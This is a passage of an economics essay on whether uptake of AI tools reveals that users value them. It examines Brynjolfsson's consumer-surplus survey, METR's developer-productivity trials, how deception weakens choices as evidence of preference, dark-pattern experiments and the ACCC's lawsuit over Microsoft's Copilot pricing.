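One answer reveals little. A person who refuses $50 values a month of access at more than $50, but could value it at $51 or $5,000. Because the offers were random, though, the share of people who refuse $50 is an estimate of the share of all users who value access at more than $50. Repeating this for all seven sums gives a demand curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a smooth version of it with a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no answers:

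Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·ln p))

Here p is the offer, and α and β are the values that best fit the answers. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, doubling the offer from $10 multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor as doubling it from $100.

The median, which is the offer that half of users would accept, was $11.48, calculated from the formula as p = e^(−α/β). The mean was $124.50, calculated as the area under the curve that shows what share of users refuse each offer from zero to $500. For example, a user who values access at $30 refuses every offer below $30, and so adds $30 to the area before averaging over users.

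To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used another survey's estimate that 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64, or about 115.33 million people, use generative AI. At $124.50 a month per user, that comes to $172.3 billion a year. They count all of this as consumer surplus because someone who gives up a subscription also stops paying for it and presumably takes that into account when answering. For comparison, they cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025.

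If this is even roughly right, it supports reading uptake as preference. The amounts people stated also fit their behavior. How often someone used AI was the strongest predictor of how much money they would want for giving it up, and the median amount was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

### A few users account for most of the total

The mean is almost eleven times the median, so a typical user values AI far less than the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents would not give up AI for a month even for $500. They value each of these responses at exactly $500, which accounts for 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the $124.50 mean. The other 88% value access at about $73 on average, and half of all users would give it up for less than $12. If everyone valued it at the median, the national total would be about $16 billion.

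The total also depends heavily on the decision to stop counting at $500. The published mean and median together imply that β is about 0.41. On a curve with that slope, about 27% of users would give up every AI tool for a month for a single dollar, while about 17% would refuse $500. The second figure is higher than the 12% who actually refused, so the curve may run somewhat high at the top, where most of the money is. The same curve gives very different totals with other caps:

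| Highest value counted per user | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | about $38 | about $53 billion |
| $200 | about $65 | about $89 billion |
| $500 (the cap in the paper) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

With a β below 1, the mean grows without limit as the cap rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap of $500 a month conservative, and it is, in the sense that some people surely value AI at more than that. But the survey didn't measure how much more, so the $172 billion, unlike the median, depends almost as much on the choice of cap as on users' answers.

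The median has grown quickly, from $0.52 a month in a smaller survey in December 2024 to about the price of a cheap lunch in March 2026. The exact rate is unclear because the paper gives two figures for July 2025, $3.39 in the results table and $2.27 in the discussion. The paper says the median rose about fivefold between July 2025 and March 2026, which fits only the lower figure. With the higher one, it rose a little more than threefold.

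An earlier estimate shows that a total can mislead when the typical user values a product so little. Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*). But at the end of that year, the median user would have given it up for a month for about fifty cents.

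The most recent figures come from *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks these surveys. It puts consumer surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Most of the growth up to March came from users valuing AI more. From March to July, the value per user fell slightly, and the total rose only because there were more users. People who took up AI later may value it less, which would lower the average even if existing users valued it as much as before.

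### Hypothetical money and free accounts

Nobody in the survey received any money or lost access to anything. A respondent who turned down $500 might have accepted it if the offer had been real, so the survey could overstate the value of AI. It could also understate it, since someone who said they would give up AI for $10 didn't have to go a month without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore classify their study as stated preference and leave checking it against real choices to future work. They argue that any bias probably affected each survey similarly, so the changes over time are more reliable than the levels. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the $172 billion estimate more reliable, because that estimate is a level.

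The figure therefore can't prove that choices reveal how much people value AI, because it comes from asking them. Unlike uptake, though, it does compare having AI with having none, because the offer was for giving up all AI tools. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini the same day. Respondents used an average of 2.6 AI products each, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Many ChatGPT users may value it very little more than its closest rival, even if they would hate to lose both. Respondents were also asked about giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so their answers can't show whether they would mind if nobody had it.

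When people use the free version of ChatGPT instead of paying for a better one, they show only that the improvements aren't worth the price to them. They might value the free version itself at $5 a month or at $500. Sceptics often object that if people really valued ChatGPT, more than one in twelve would pay for it, but the share who pay doesn't measure how much everyone else values the free version.

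The same reasoning limits what the 100 million subscriptions show. When people pay for a subscription themselves, that is real evidence of demand, but only for the extra features. Free use shows only that people find ChatGPT worth the trouble. The survey suggests that for many it isn't worth much more than that, since roughly a quarter of users would apparently accept a dollar to give up AI altogether for a month. Free use also can't show that the benefit to users exceeds the cost of the computing, because users don't see that cost.

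So the objection fails against Masley, who claims only that users get something out of ChatGPT. It is stronger against anyone who infers from ChatGPT's billion users that a billion people would badly miss it.

### Can users tell whether a tool helps them?

Both the uptake figures and the survey answers depend on users' judgment of what AI does for them. If users overestimate the benefit, they will overuse the product and overstate its value, even if nobody has misled them. The best-known evidence that users can make this mistake comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems.

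For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each submitted a list of real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use any AI tools they liked or had to work without generative AI. METR, which ran the study, paid the programmers $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

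The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The result is especially surprising because the programmers were free not to use AI. An extra option can't slow down people who care only about speed and know which option is faster, because they can ignore it when it's slower. So the programmers must have misjudged what would be faster, cared about something besides speed, or both.

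The programmers clearly misjudged the difference AI made, even though their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). The effect of AI is much harder to judge than the length of a task, because a programmer does each task only once. If a bug takes 70 minutes to fix with AI, the programmer doesn't see that it would have taken 60 without it. A programmer could compare averages, but each completed only about 15 tasks, and these ranged from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would be easy to miss. Even with all 246 tasks, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

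Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One of them spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and doing it by hand.

This counts against a premise of Masley's argument. The programmers were intelligent, experienced and motivated, and they were judging a tool they worked with directly. They still got the direction of its effect on their speed wrong, and using it for dozens of hours hardly changed their minds. The reason is that they had no way to compare their speed with and without it.

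Masley's conclusion holds up better than the premise. After the study, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them had used during it. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the programmers got significant value from Cursor, and think it unlikely that they kept using it only because they misjudged their speed. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. A person may sensibly accept working somewhat more slowly if the work is less tiring. If that was their reason, their choice revealed a real preference, and only their explanation of it was wrong. The trial can't show how many would have kept using Cursor after learning that it slowed them down.

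The 19% figure is out of date because the programmers mainly used much older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also warned at the time against generalising from experts working on large projects they knew very well, where AI had the least to add.

### Programmers who would rather not work without it

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks they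 were assigned to do without AI.

The results METR (2026) did get, from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, suggest that AI saves time. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because the trial lacked the people and tasks that AI would help most, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much larger.

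Unlike the answers in the Stanford survey, the refusals were choices with money at stake. METR offered programmers $50 an hour to work on projects and tasks they chose themselves, on condition that they did about half of the work without AI, and some refused. The refusals seem to show a high willingness to accept, though some programmers may have refused because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour and experienced programmers can earn more than $50 elsewhere. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason and the pay cut a contributing one.

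METR's argument that the missing tasks would have shown larger savings is also somewhat circular, because it relies on programmers' beliefs about where AI helps them most, and the first trial showed that such beliefs can be badly wrong. The programmers in that trial thought they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower. That is a large error, but far too small to make a 20-hour job look like a 2-hour one. Someone who reports a tenfold gain on a task could be exaggerating a great deal and still be right that AI helps.

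The second trial restores some support for Masley's argument, because people who kept using AI tools in 2025 despite being slower with them may well have been faster with them a year later. It also shows why a tool can be widely used without good evidence that it helps. The more people want a tool, the harder it is to find anyone willing to work without it for long enough to check.

METR has since tried a way around this. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone used AI, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, so the design avoids the problem of refusals, but it can't show how either group would have done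 without AI. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the slowdown of early 2025 describes the current tools.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even if people are right that AI saves them time, that doesn't show how much AI is worth. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. The two can differ because AI changes what people decide to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that might have taken days to build by hand. If the researcher would never have built it by hand, the dashboard wasn't worth days of work to them, so the time saved overstates the value they gained.

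A person who saves time by using AI may create work for somebody else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of software work at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' output of software didn't rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, the delay came from code review, in which colleagues check changes before the firm uses them. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. A programmer at one of these firms could be right that AI speeds up their own work, but their choice to use it wouldn't reflect the extra work for their reviewers.

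Coding help makes up only 4.6% of ChatGPT requests, while practical advice has become the largest category at 28.1%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Users can judge the results of some of these requests better than METR's programmers could judge their own speed. A person who asks for a politer version of an angry email can compare it with the original, and someone who asks for a recipe can cook the dish and taste it.

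Advice about a job offer or a quarrel with a relative is much harder to judge. The user sees what happened after they followed it, but not what would have happened if they had asked a friend or decided alone, and they can't repeat the decision to find out. They may also rate the advice highly because it was pleasant to read or agreed with them. If people keep returning to ChatGPT for this kind of help, that is good evidence that they like having it, but much weaker evidence that it improves their decisions.

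## Why a choice induced by deception says little about what the person wants

The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their tools without anyone misleading them. Honest mistakes like theirs can push people towards a product or away from it. But someone who deceives customers is usually trying to get them to make one particular choice, and if the deception works, most of them will make it regardless of what they want.

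A choice is induced by deception when a person makes it because someone gave them a false belief or hid a relevant fact. The petrol drinker's choice would count if a friend had filled the gin bottle with petrol as a joke.

### How people with opposite wants come to choose alike

Suppose a company stores people's photos for $10 a month, and customers who cancel can download their photos for free. Maya thinks the service is worth the money and Leo doesn't. Both know the facts, so when their subscriptions come up for renewal, Maya renews and Leo cancels. An observer can tell from these choices alone which of them wants the service.

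Now suppose the company first emails both of them, falsely claiming that it deletes the photos of anyone who cancels. Maya renews as before. Leo renews too, because he doesn't want to lose the pictures of his children. The email hasn't changed how much either of them wants the service, but it has changed the options Leo thinks he has. He believes he must either pay or lose his photos, when he could stop paying and keep them.

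What people choose depends on what they want, which options they think they have, and what they believe about those options. An observer sees only the choice, and can infer the wants from it only if people who wanted different things would have chosen differently. The email misled Maya and Leo about their options, and both picked the same one, so the observer can't tell from their choices that they wanted different things. A lie about the product would have the same effect. If the company had told the truth about cancelling but falsely claimed that its service repaired damaged photos, Leo might have renewed to get the repairs.

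The more effective a deception is, the less evidence a sale gives about whether the customer wanted the service. If the deception worked on everyone, customers would renew whether or not they wanted the service, so a renewal would be no evidence either way.

### What a renewal is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures this loss. It is how many times more likely someone is to choose the product if they want it than if they don't.

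Suppose the photo company has 1,000 customers and 300 of them want the service, meaning they would pay for it if they knew the facts. When customers are informed, 90% of those who want the service renew, and so do 10% of the rest, mostly because they forget to cancel. When the company deceives them, 95% of those who want it renew, and so do 85% of the rest.

| Customers | Renewals from the 300 who want it | Renewals from the 700 who don't | All renewals | Share of renewals from people who want it |
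|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 270 | 70 | 340 | 79% |
| Deceived | 285 | 595 | 880 | 32% |

The odds that a customer wants the service start at 3 to 7, since 300 customers want it and 700 don't. An observer who sees a customer renew should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio. For informed customers the ratio is 90/10, or 9, which gives odds of 27 to 7 and raises the probability that the customer wants the service from 30% to 79%. For deceived customers the ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, which gives odds of about 3.35 to 7 and raises the probability only to 32%.

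Meanwhile, renewals have risen from 340 to 880. Anyone who judged the service by its uptake would conclude that it had become far more popular, even though the same 300 people want it as before.

Counting more customers doesn't solve the problem. If a share w of customers want the service, the share who renew is 10% + 80% × w when they are informed and 85% + 10% × w when they are deceived. In principle, an observer could work out w from either formula. But among deceived customers, the renewal rate is 86% if a tenth of them want the service and 90% if half do. An observer whose estimate of the renewal rate among people who don't want the service was wrong by two points would therefore be wrong by about 20 points about how many customers want it. With informed customers, the same error would change the result by only about 2.5 points.

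A probability of 32% is close to the observer's initial 30%, so this doesn't show that deceived customers don't want the service. Cancellations remain fairly informative. Of the 120 deceived customers who cancel, 105 don't want the service, so a cancellation lowers the probability that a customer wants it from 30% to 12.5%.

Leo's renewal still shows that he would rather pay 10 dollars a month than lose his photos, which were the options he believed he had. That preference is real, and a company selling backup disks might find it useful. But people who say that customers want a service usually mean that customers prefer it to what they would really have without it, and this isn't true of Leo.

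### Lies that make no difference

Some lies are immaterial, meaning that people would have made the same choice without them. If the photo company had falsely claimed that its founders met at university, the renewal rates would presumably still have been 90% and 10%, and the likelihood ratio would still be 9. American consumer law has a similar test: the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception covers misleading claims only if they are likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product (Wilkinson-Ryan, *The Psychology of Misleadingness*, 2025).

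A lie also doesn't make a choice weaker evidence of what people want if they see through it, but nearly all of them have to. Suppose half of the photo company's customers know that the email is false, and that those who want the service are as likely to know this as those who don't. A renewal then raises the probability that a customer wants the service to 45%. If nine in ten know, a renewal raises it to 69%, still ten points lower than if everyone knew, because the remaining tenth raise the number of renewals by people who don't want the service from 70 to about 120.

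It can be hard to guess which false beliefs will affect a choice. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether readers care who wrote a story. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT had written it and led the other half to believe Brown had.

Abel and Johnson stopped the story partway through and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. Readers had a reason to answer honestly because a random draw would set the required amount of money or time, and they would get the ending only if they had offered at least that much.

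Readers who thought AI had written the story rated its quality 0.28 standard deviations lower, and the gaps were largest for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the label had no significant effect on what readers would pay. They offered about 18 cents on average, and the groups differed by only 0.2 cents. The time they were willing to work differed by 0.04 minutes, and the time they spent reading by about 2%. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect on willingness to pay of more than 0.18 standard deviations.

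So the same false belief can affect one inference but not another. Readers who thought Brown was the author rated the story more highly than they would have if they had known the truth. But their payments seem to show how much they wanted to read the ending as reliably as anyone else's.

Readers' stated preferences did not predict their payments either. Afterwards, 37% of readers said they would pay more for a story by a human. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but hardly changed what they would pay. They may still have been sincere, because they were already partway through the story, and curiosity about the ending may have outweighed a dislike of AI that would have stopped them from starting it. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their results may not apply to the decision to start reading, so putting Brown's name on the cover of a book could still be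 a material lie.

### What people can learn from using a product

If a shop sells a blunt knife as a sharp one, the buyer will find out when they first use it. Buying the same knife again is then decent evidence that they want it. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) builds a theory of choice on this idea. It assumes that people make mistakes because of cognitive limits but stop making them once they have experienced the options, and uses this assumption to identify the preferences that matter for welfare.

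But although using a product can correct false beliefs about it, people only learn that they were wrong about the alternatives by trying them or hearing about them from someone else. Leo could use the photo service for years without learning that the email was false, because the lie was about what happens when customers leave. Microsoft 365 subscribers who renewed without knowing that they could get a cheaper plan without Copilot were in much the same position.

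This limits how much an observer can learn from repeated choices. If Leo renews every month for a year, a single false belief can explain all 12 renewals. If the people who believed the email in January still believe it in December, the later renewals add almost nothing, and the probability that he wants the service stays near 32%. An observer who treated the renewals as 12 separate pieces of evidence, and multiplied the odds by 1.12 each time, would wrongly put it at 62%. Repeated use is better evidence in the case of ChatGPT, because most users know that they can stop and that there are other chatbots.

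Using a product doesn't reveal all of its qualities. In METR's study, programmers used AI tools for dozens of hours without noticing that the tools slowed them down. Someone who picks a chatbot because its maker promises to keep conversations private could use it every day without finding out that the promise is false.

Using an AI product can even create false beliefs about it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues, with support from laboratory experiments, that people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. They treat a failure at a task that is easy for humans, or a success at one that is hard, as strong evidence of how well the AI performs overall. So a user who sees a chatbot solve a difficult maths problem may then trust it with a simple task that it gets wrong.

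### How often hidden information changes choices

To measure how often a deceptive design leads people to choose against their own preferences, researchers need evidence of those preferences other than the choice itself. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) met this requirement in two experiments on dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

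In the first experiment, 7,430 people in six European countries stated how much data protection was worth to them in an entertainment package. They then chose between two packages that were equivalent except for the price and whether their data was protected or sold to third parties. Bogliacino and colleagues set the price difference 2.50 euros below the value each person had put on data protection, so anyone who took the unprotected package contradicted their earlier answer. Participants earned the equivalent of 5 euros for a consistent choice and 50 cents for an inconsistent one.

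Some participants saw a plain page. On another version, participants had to click on three dots to find out what each package did with their data. A third version promoted the unprotected package with a message telling people not to waste time looking for something to watch. A fourth added a picture chosen to suit the participant's personality.

Among people who had time to think, 38% chose inconsistently on the plain page. Putting the information behind three dots raised that share by 12 percentage points, the message raised it by 6, and the message with the picture raised it by 10. The effects were smaller under time pressure, which had already raised inconsistent choices on the plain page to 45%. Bogliacino and colleagues found no significant difference when they showed people a summary of their choice and asked them to confirm or change it. So a company can't show that customers understood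 a choice just by pointing out that they confirmed it.

In the second experiment, with 409 people in Italy, Bogliacino and colleagues assigned each person a value in points for every feature, so they did not have to rely on participants to report their own preferences. Each person earned the value of the package they chose minus its price, and the protected package always yielded more points. On the plain page, 36% of participants still chose the unprotected one. When participants had to click on three dots to see the information about data, 79% chose it, and average earnings fell from 4.1 points to 2.9.

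Everyone in this experiment had reason to prefer the protected package, so the results give only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. On the plain page, 36% chose the unprotected package, and with the three dots, 79% did. If everyone who really preferred the unprotected package chose it, they would be about 2.8 times as likely to choose it as people who preferred the protected one on the plain page, but only about 1.3 times as likely with the three dots. If 30% of buyers preferred the unprotected package, seeing someone choose it would raise the probability that they preferred it to at most 54% on the plain page and 35% with the three dots.

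In the first experiment, the three dots lowered the same ceiling only from about 2.6 to 2.0 for people who had time to think. Because the effect of one design varied this much, neither experiment shows how badly a particular company's website distorts its customers' choices. But the design distorted choices even though nobody lied about the packages and participants could have found the missing information with one click. More than a third of them also chose badly when there was no dark pattern, which is a reason to be careful about reading much into a single choice even when the seller is honest.

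### Advertising and persuasion

This argument may seem to apply too broadly, because every seller tries to influence customers. If the photo company's email makes renewals nearly worthless as evidence of what customers want, perhaps all advertising has the same effect, and no purchase shows what anyone wants.

But persuasion can also bring people's choices closer to what they want. If the photo company sent an honest reminder before each renewal date, fewer people like Leo would forget to cancel, and the likelihood ratio would rise above 9. An advertisement can help in the same way by telling people about a product they have never heard of.

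Bogliacino and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. One version of the page promoted the unprotected package with a coloured button and a tag that began "Selected for you!", and 53% of participants chose it, compared with 36% on the plain page. Another version used the same techniques to promote the protected package, and the unprotected package's share fell to 21%. Average earnings hardly changed with this version, so the benefit to participants was small. Both designs influenced choices about equally, but the first led more people to choose against their preferences, while the second led fewer.

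It therefore doesn't much matter whether a seller's methods are legally deceptive when judging what a choice shows. The tag and button made choices less informative without stating anything false about the packages. A café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world is false, but hardly anyone believes it, so the café's sales are still good evidence that people like the coffee.

Advertisements that change what people want are harder to deal with. Someone who buys a perfume because the advertisement made it seem glamorous may have no false beliefs about it. The purchase then reveals a preference that the seller helped to create. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) uses the term "manipulation externality" for cases in which someone alters the preferences that an economist would use to judge whether a person is better off. The likelihood ratio doesn't show whether satisfying such a preference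 is good for the buyer. That depends on how the buyer came to have it, as with Elster's fox.

### Finding the preference behind a mistake

An observer who knows what false belief someone held can sometimes work out the preference behind their choice. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes a three-step method. The observer first looks for choices that amount to bets, which show what the person believes because nearly everyone prefers more money to less. The observer then compares these beliefs with the facts. If the beliefs are wrong, the observer looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's other choices, and uses it to infer their preferences.

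*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives an example. A fair coin has just come up heads three times. A person can take a bet that pays 120 dollars on heads and 90 on tails, or one that pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails. They take the second, although it pays less on average. After three tails, they make the opposite choice. It is much more likely that they believe tails is "due" after a run of heads (the gambler's fallacy) than that they have a peculiar taste for betting against recent results.

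The same person then chooses between gambles that pay in fruit. After three heads, they could have 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails, but they prefer 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails. This would puzzle an observer who assumes that people don't make mistakes, because the person gives up a piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands. But the person expects tails, so they are giving up some fruit for what they think is a better chance of getting oranges. An observer who knows this can infer that they like oranges more than apples, and would choose oranges if no coin were involved.

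Bets can also measure how strongly someone holds a belief. The observer offers a choice between two bets and varies r between 0 and 1. The first bet pays a dollar with probability 1 − r if some event happens, and the second pays a dollar with probability r if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has probability p will put their chance of winning at p(1 − r) for the first bet and (1 − p)r for the second. The first is better whenever r is less than p, so the value of r at which the person switches to the second bet is p.

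The photo company's customers could bet on whether it deletes the photos of people who cancel. If Leo switched at 0.95, that would show that he believed the email and that his renewal is poor evidence of what he wants. A customer who switched near 0 and renewed anyway probably does want the service. Ideally, Leo would bet on what happens to a stranger's photos, because Köszegi and Rabin warn that bets are unreliable when people already have a stake in the outcome. For example, an investor might bet on a crash because that is when they would most need the money.

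A mistake can have several explanations. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, but asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she gave in to the pain against her better judgment.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, sees this as a general problem. Once economists allow that people don't always choose what they prefer, many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and it is hard to justify picking one. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary revealed preference has the same problem. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might, as far as their choices show, be happiest if somebody imposed the death on them without asking. Economists dismiss this possibility because it is absurd, but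 no choice could rule it out, so some assumption is unavoidable. Deception seems to be one of the easier cases for Köszegi and Rabin's method, because the observer can often read what the deceiver said.

### Setting the choice aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks options by a person's choices, without guessing at the preferences behind them. It counts one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, it doesn't rank the two options.

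Leo's choices conflict, because he cancels when he knows the facts and renews after reading the email. Both times he could in fact have cancelled and kept his photos. Bernheim and Rangel say that economists should set aside any choice in which the person was wrong about the available options. This rules out the renewal, and the remaining choice shows that Leo is better off cancelling.

They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under better ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers that they want to be hit by a car, because they cross differently when they notice the traffic.

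To decide which choices are suspect, economists need evidence besides the choices themselves. Suppose someone picks one option when they hear both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what they want. Bernheim and Rangel would even consider brain scans as evidence, but they think it may often be enough to test whether the person knew some critical fact.

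An economist could instead keep the choice as evidence and treat it as a choice among the options the person thought they had, much as Thoma recommends. Bernheim and Rangel accept this in principle but suspect that in most cases nobody knows enough about what the person perceived to do it. The photo company's email would help, but it shows only what Leo read, and he may not have believed all of it.

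Setting a choice aside means treating its likelihood ratio as exactly 1. This loses very little evidence in the photo company's case, where the ratio is 1.12, but it discards useful evidence when deception is less effective. The rule also requires some informed choices to use instead, and there may be none if the company sends its email to every customer before every renewal.

### Does discounting choices license paternalism?

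If an economist can say that Leo didn't want what he chose, a government could say the same about anyone and start choosing for them. Caplan has a similar worry about psychiatrists who treat choices they find strange as symptoms.

But an economist can doubt that Leo's renewal shows he wants the service without overruling his choice. The obvious way to find out whether he wants it is to tell him the truth and let him choose again, which gives him more control over the decision than the company did. Köszegi and Rabin likewise point out that they infer people's goals from those people's own behaviour, so they respect a person's values even when they disagree with a particular choice.

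People also judge some of their own choices to be mistakes when they get the chance to reconsider them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people, with money at stake, which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The same people then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke the rules they had selected. Many changed their choices to follow the rules.

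Respecting a choice can also mean holding someone to it, whether or not it shows what they wanted. Wilkinson-Ryan surveyed 1,501 Americans about misleading advertisements. In one scenario, a shop advertises a refrigerator for $499 and states in small print that the total cost is $623. A customer called Erin pays a deposit, although she would rather buy a different model than pay $623. About 90% of the respondents who read this version called the advertisement misleading, but 52% still said that Erin had agreed to the transaction. They may be right about who should bear the cost, but Erin didn't want the refrigerator at that price.

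Another scenario involved a "no fee" bank account that charged a fee to customers with low balances. Depending on the wording of the small print, 73% to 79% of respondents wanted to ban the advertisement, but only about a quarter thought the customer should have a legal right to cancel. Many people evidently want to stop companies from misleading customers without letting misled customers cancel. Such a ban isn't paternalistic towards buyers, because it restricts what sellers can say and leaves buyers free to choose.

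The objection has more force when someone can't make an informed choice at all. For people with severe dementia and for young children, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound. They acknowledge that this is paternalism. It would be hard to justify for an adult who could learn the facts.

Critics may also call any choice they dislike misinformed. Bernheim and Rangel respond by treating doubtful choices as suspect only provisionally, and checking how much the conclusions change when those choices are counted. A critic of the photo service should be able to name the missing fact, show that customers didn't know it, and show that those who learn it are less likely to renew. If they renew just as often once they know, the critic should accept that the lie made no difference to their choice.

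## Microsoft 365 and Copilot: renewing without being told of the cheaper plan

A court case in Australia closely resembles the photo company example. Microsoft 365, which many people still call Office, is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage. In October 2025 the country's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Microsoft. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million home subscribers into thinking they had to accept an AI assistant at a higher price or cancel. Microsoft is defending the case, and no court has found that it broke the law.

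### What Microsoft told its subscribers

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft announced in a blog post that it was adding its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Personal and Family plans in Australia. It also raised the prices from each subscriber's next renewal. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179.

Over the next three months, Microsoft emailed the roughly 2.7 million subscribers who had automatic renewal turned on. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which sets out its claim for the court, Microsoft told them the new price and said it would charge that price unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing. In a second email, seven days before the renewal date, it repeated that they would pay the new price unless they cancelled.

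But subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which had the same apps without Copilot at the old price. Microsoft didn't mention this plan in the blog post or in either email. According to the ACCC, subscribers could find it only by going to their account page, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a Personal plan for A$109 on 19 April 2024. They received the first email in January 2025 and the second on 13 April. Six days later, Microsoft renewed their plan for A$159. They did not know that they could have kept the same apps for A$109.

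The ACCC alleges that Microsoft knew many consumers were sceptical of Copilot and deliberately hid the Classic plan to increase Copilot's uptake. The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said the ACCC believes that "many Microsoft 365 customers would have opted for the Classic plan" if they had known about all their options, but she didn't estimate how many.

### Microsoft's apology and its defence

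Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised. It wrote that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel their subscription", and that it had fallen short of its standards. It also emailed Australian subscribers to set out both plans and their prices. Microsoft would refund the difference in price to those who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. Subscribers who wanted to keep Copilot didn't have to do anything.

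Microsoft has still chosen to fight the case. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's account of the defence, reports that Microsoft accepts that it raised the prices, that it sent the emails in the terms the ACCC alleges, and that it left Classic out of them. It disputes that this was misleading, and makes several arguments:

- People who subscribe to software expect it to change, and "delivering the latest innovations" is the essence of what they pay for.
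- Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people who had started to cancel. It would not receive further AI-related updates, and Microsoft would eventually discontinue it.
- The emails pointed subscribers to information about managing or cancelling their plans.
- In January 2025 Microsoft published a support article and a blog post explaining that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time.

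Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have difficulty persuading the court. Australian judges look at the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary reader, and someone who reads about two choices will probably assume there isn't a third. The firm thinks Microsoft's later posts would not necessarily correct that impression.

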